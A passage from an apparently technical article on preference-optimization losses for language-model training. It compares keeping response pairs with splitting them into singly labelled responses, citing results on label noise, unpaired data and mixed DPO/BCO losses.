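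A developer who has both comparisons and ratings can use both. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) gives DPO the difference between the ratings of the two responses in each pair. It proves that this speeds up learning when the differences are accurate, and that the method tolerates some error in them.

### When to split them

Noise alone is a weak reason to split pairs, though noisy or contradictory judgments are the usual argument for doing so. Other methods besides the sigmoid loss can allow for noise while keeping the pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped some UltraFeedback labels and measured win rates against a DPO model trained for longer on clean labels. After one epoch, ordinary DPO scored 37.8% with no flips and 26.4% with the most flips. The reliability-weighted version did better at both levels, scoring 48.8% and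 31.6%, though it lost more points to the noise.

The case for separate labels is stronger when many responses have no partner. In the data that Yao and colleagues filtered, only 614 prompts had both a desirable and an undesirable response, which yielded 742 pairs. KTO could use all 1,871 rows and scored 0.15 points higher on MT-Bench than DPO did on the pairs. The loss and the amount of data both differed, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone, but a developer with similar data would have to choose between the same two options.

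When a dataset mixes pairs with single responses, the loss has to accept single responses, but the pairs can still be kept together. SSPO works this way, and so could Mixed Preference Optimization, from *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). It adds a DPO loss on each pair, a BCO loss on each response separately and an ordinary training loss on the chosen response. Its developers introduced it after DPO alone produced repetitive answers and poor reasoning. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) uses the same combination. A developer who also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could apply the BCO loss to every response and the DPO loss only to paired responses.
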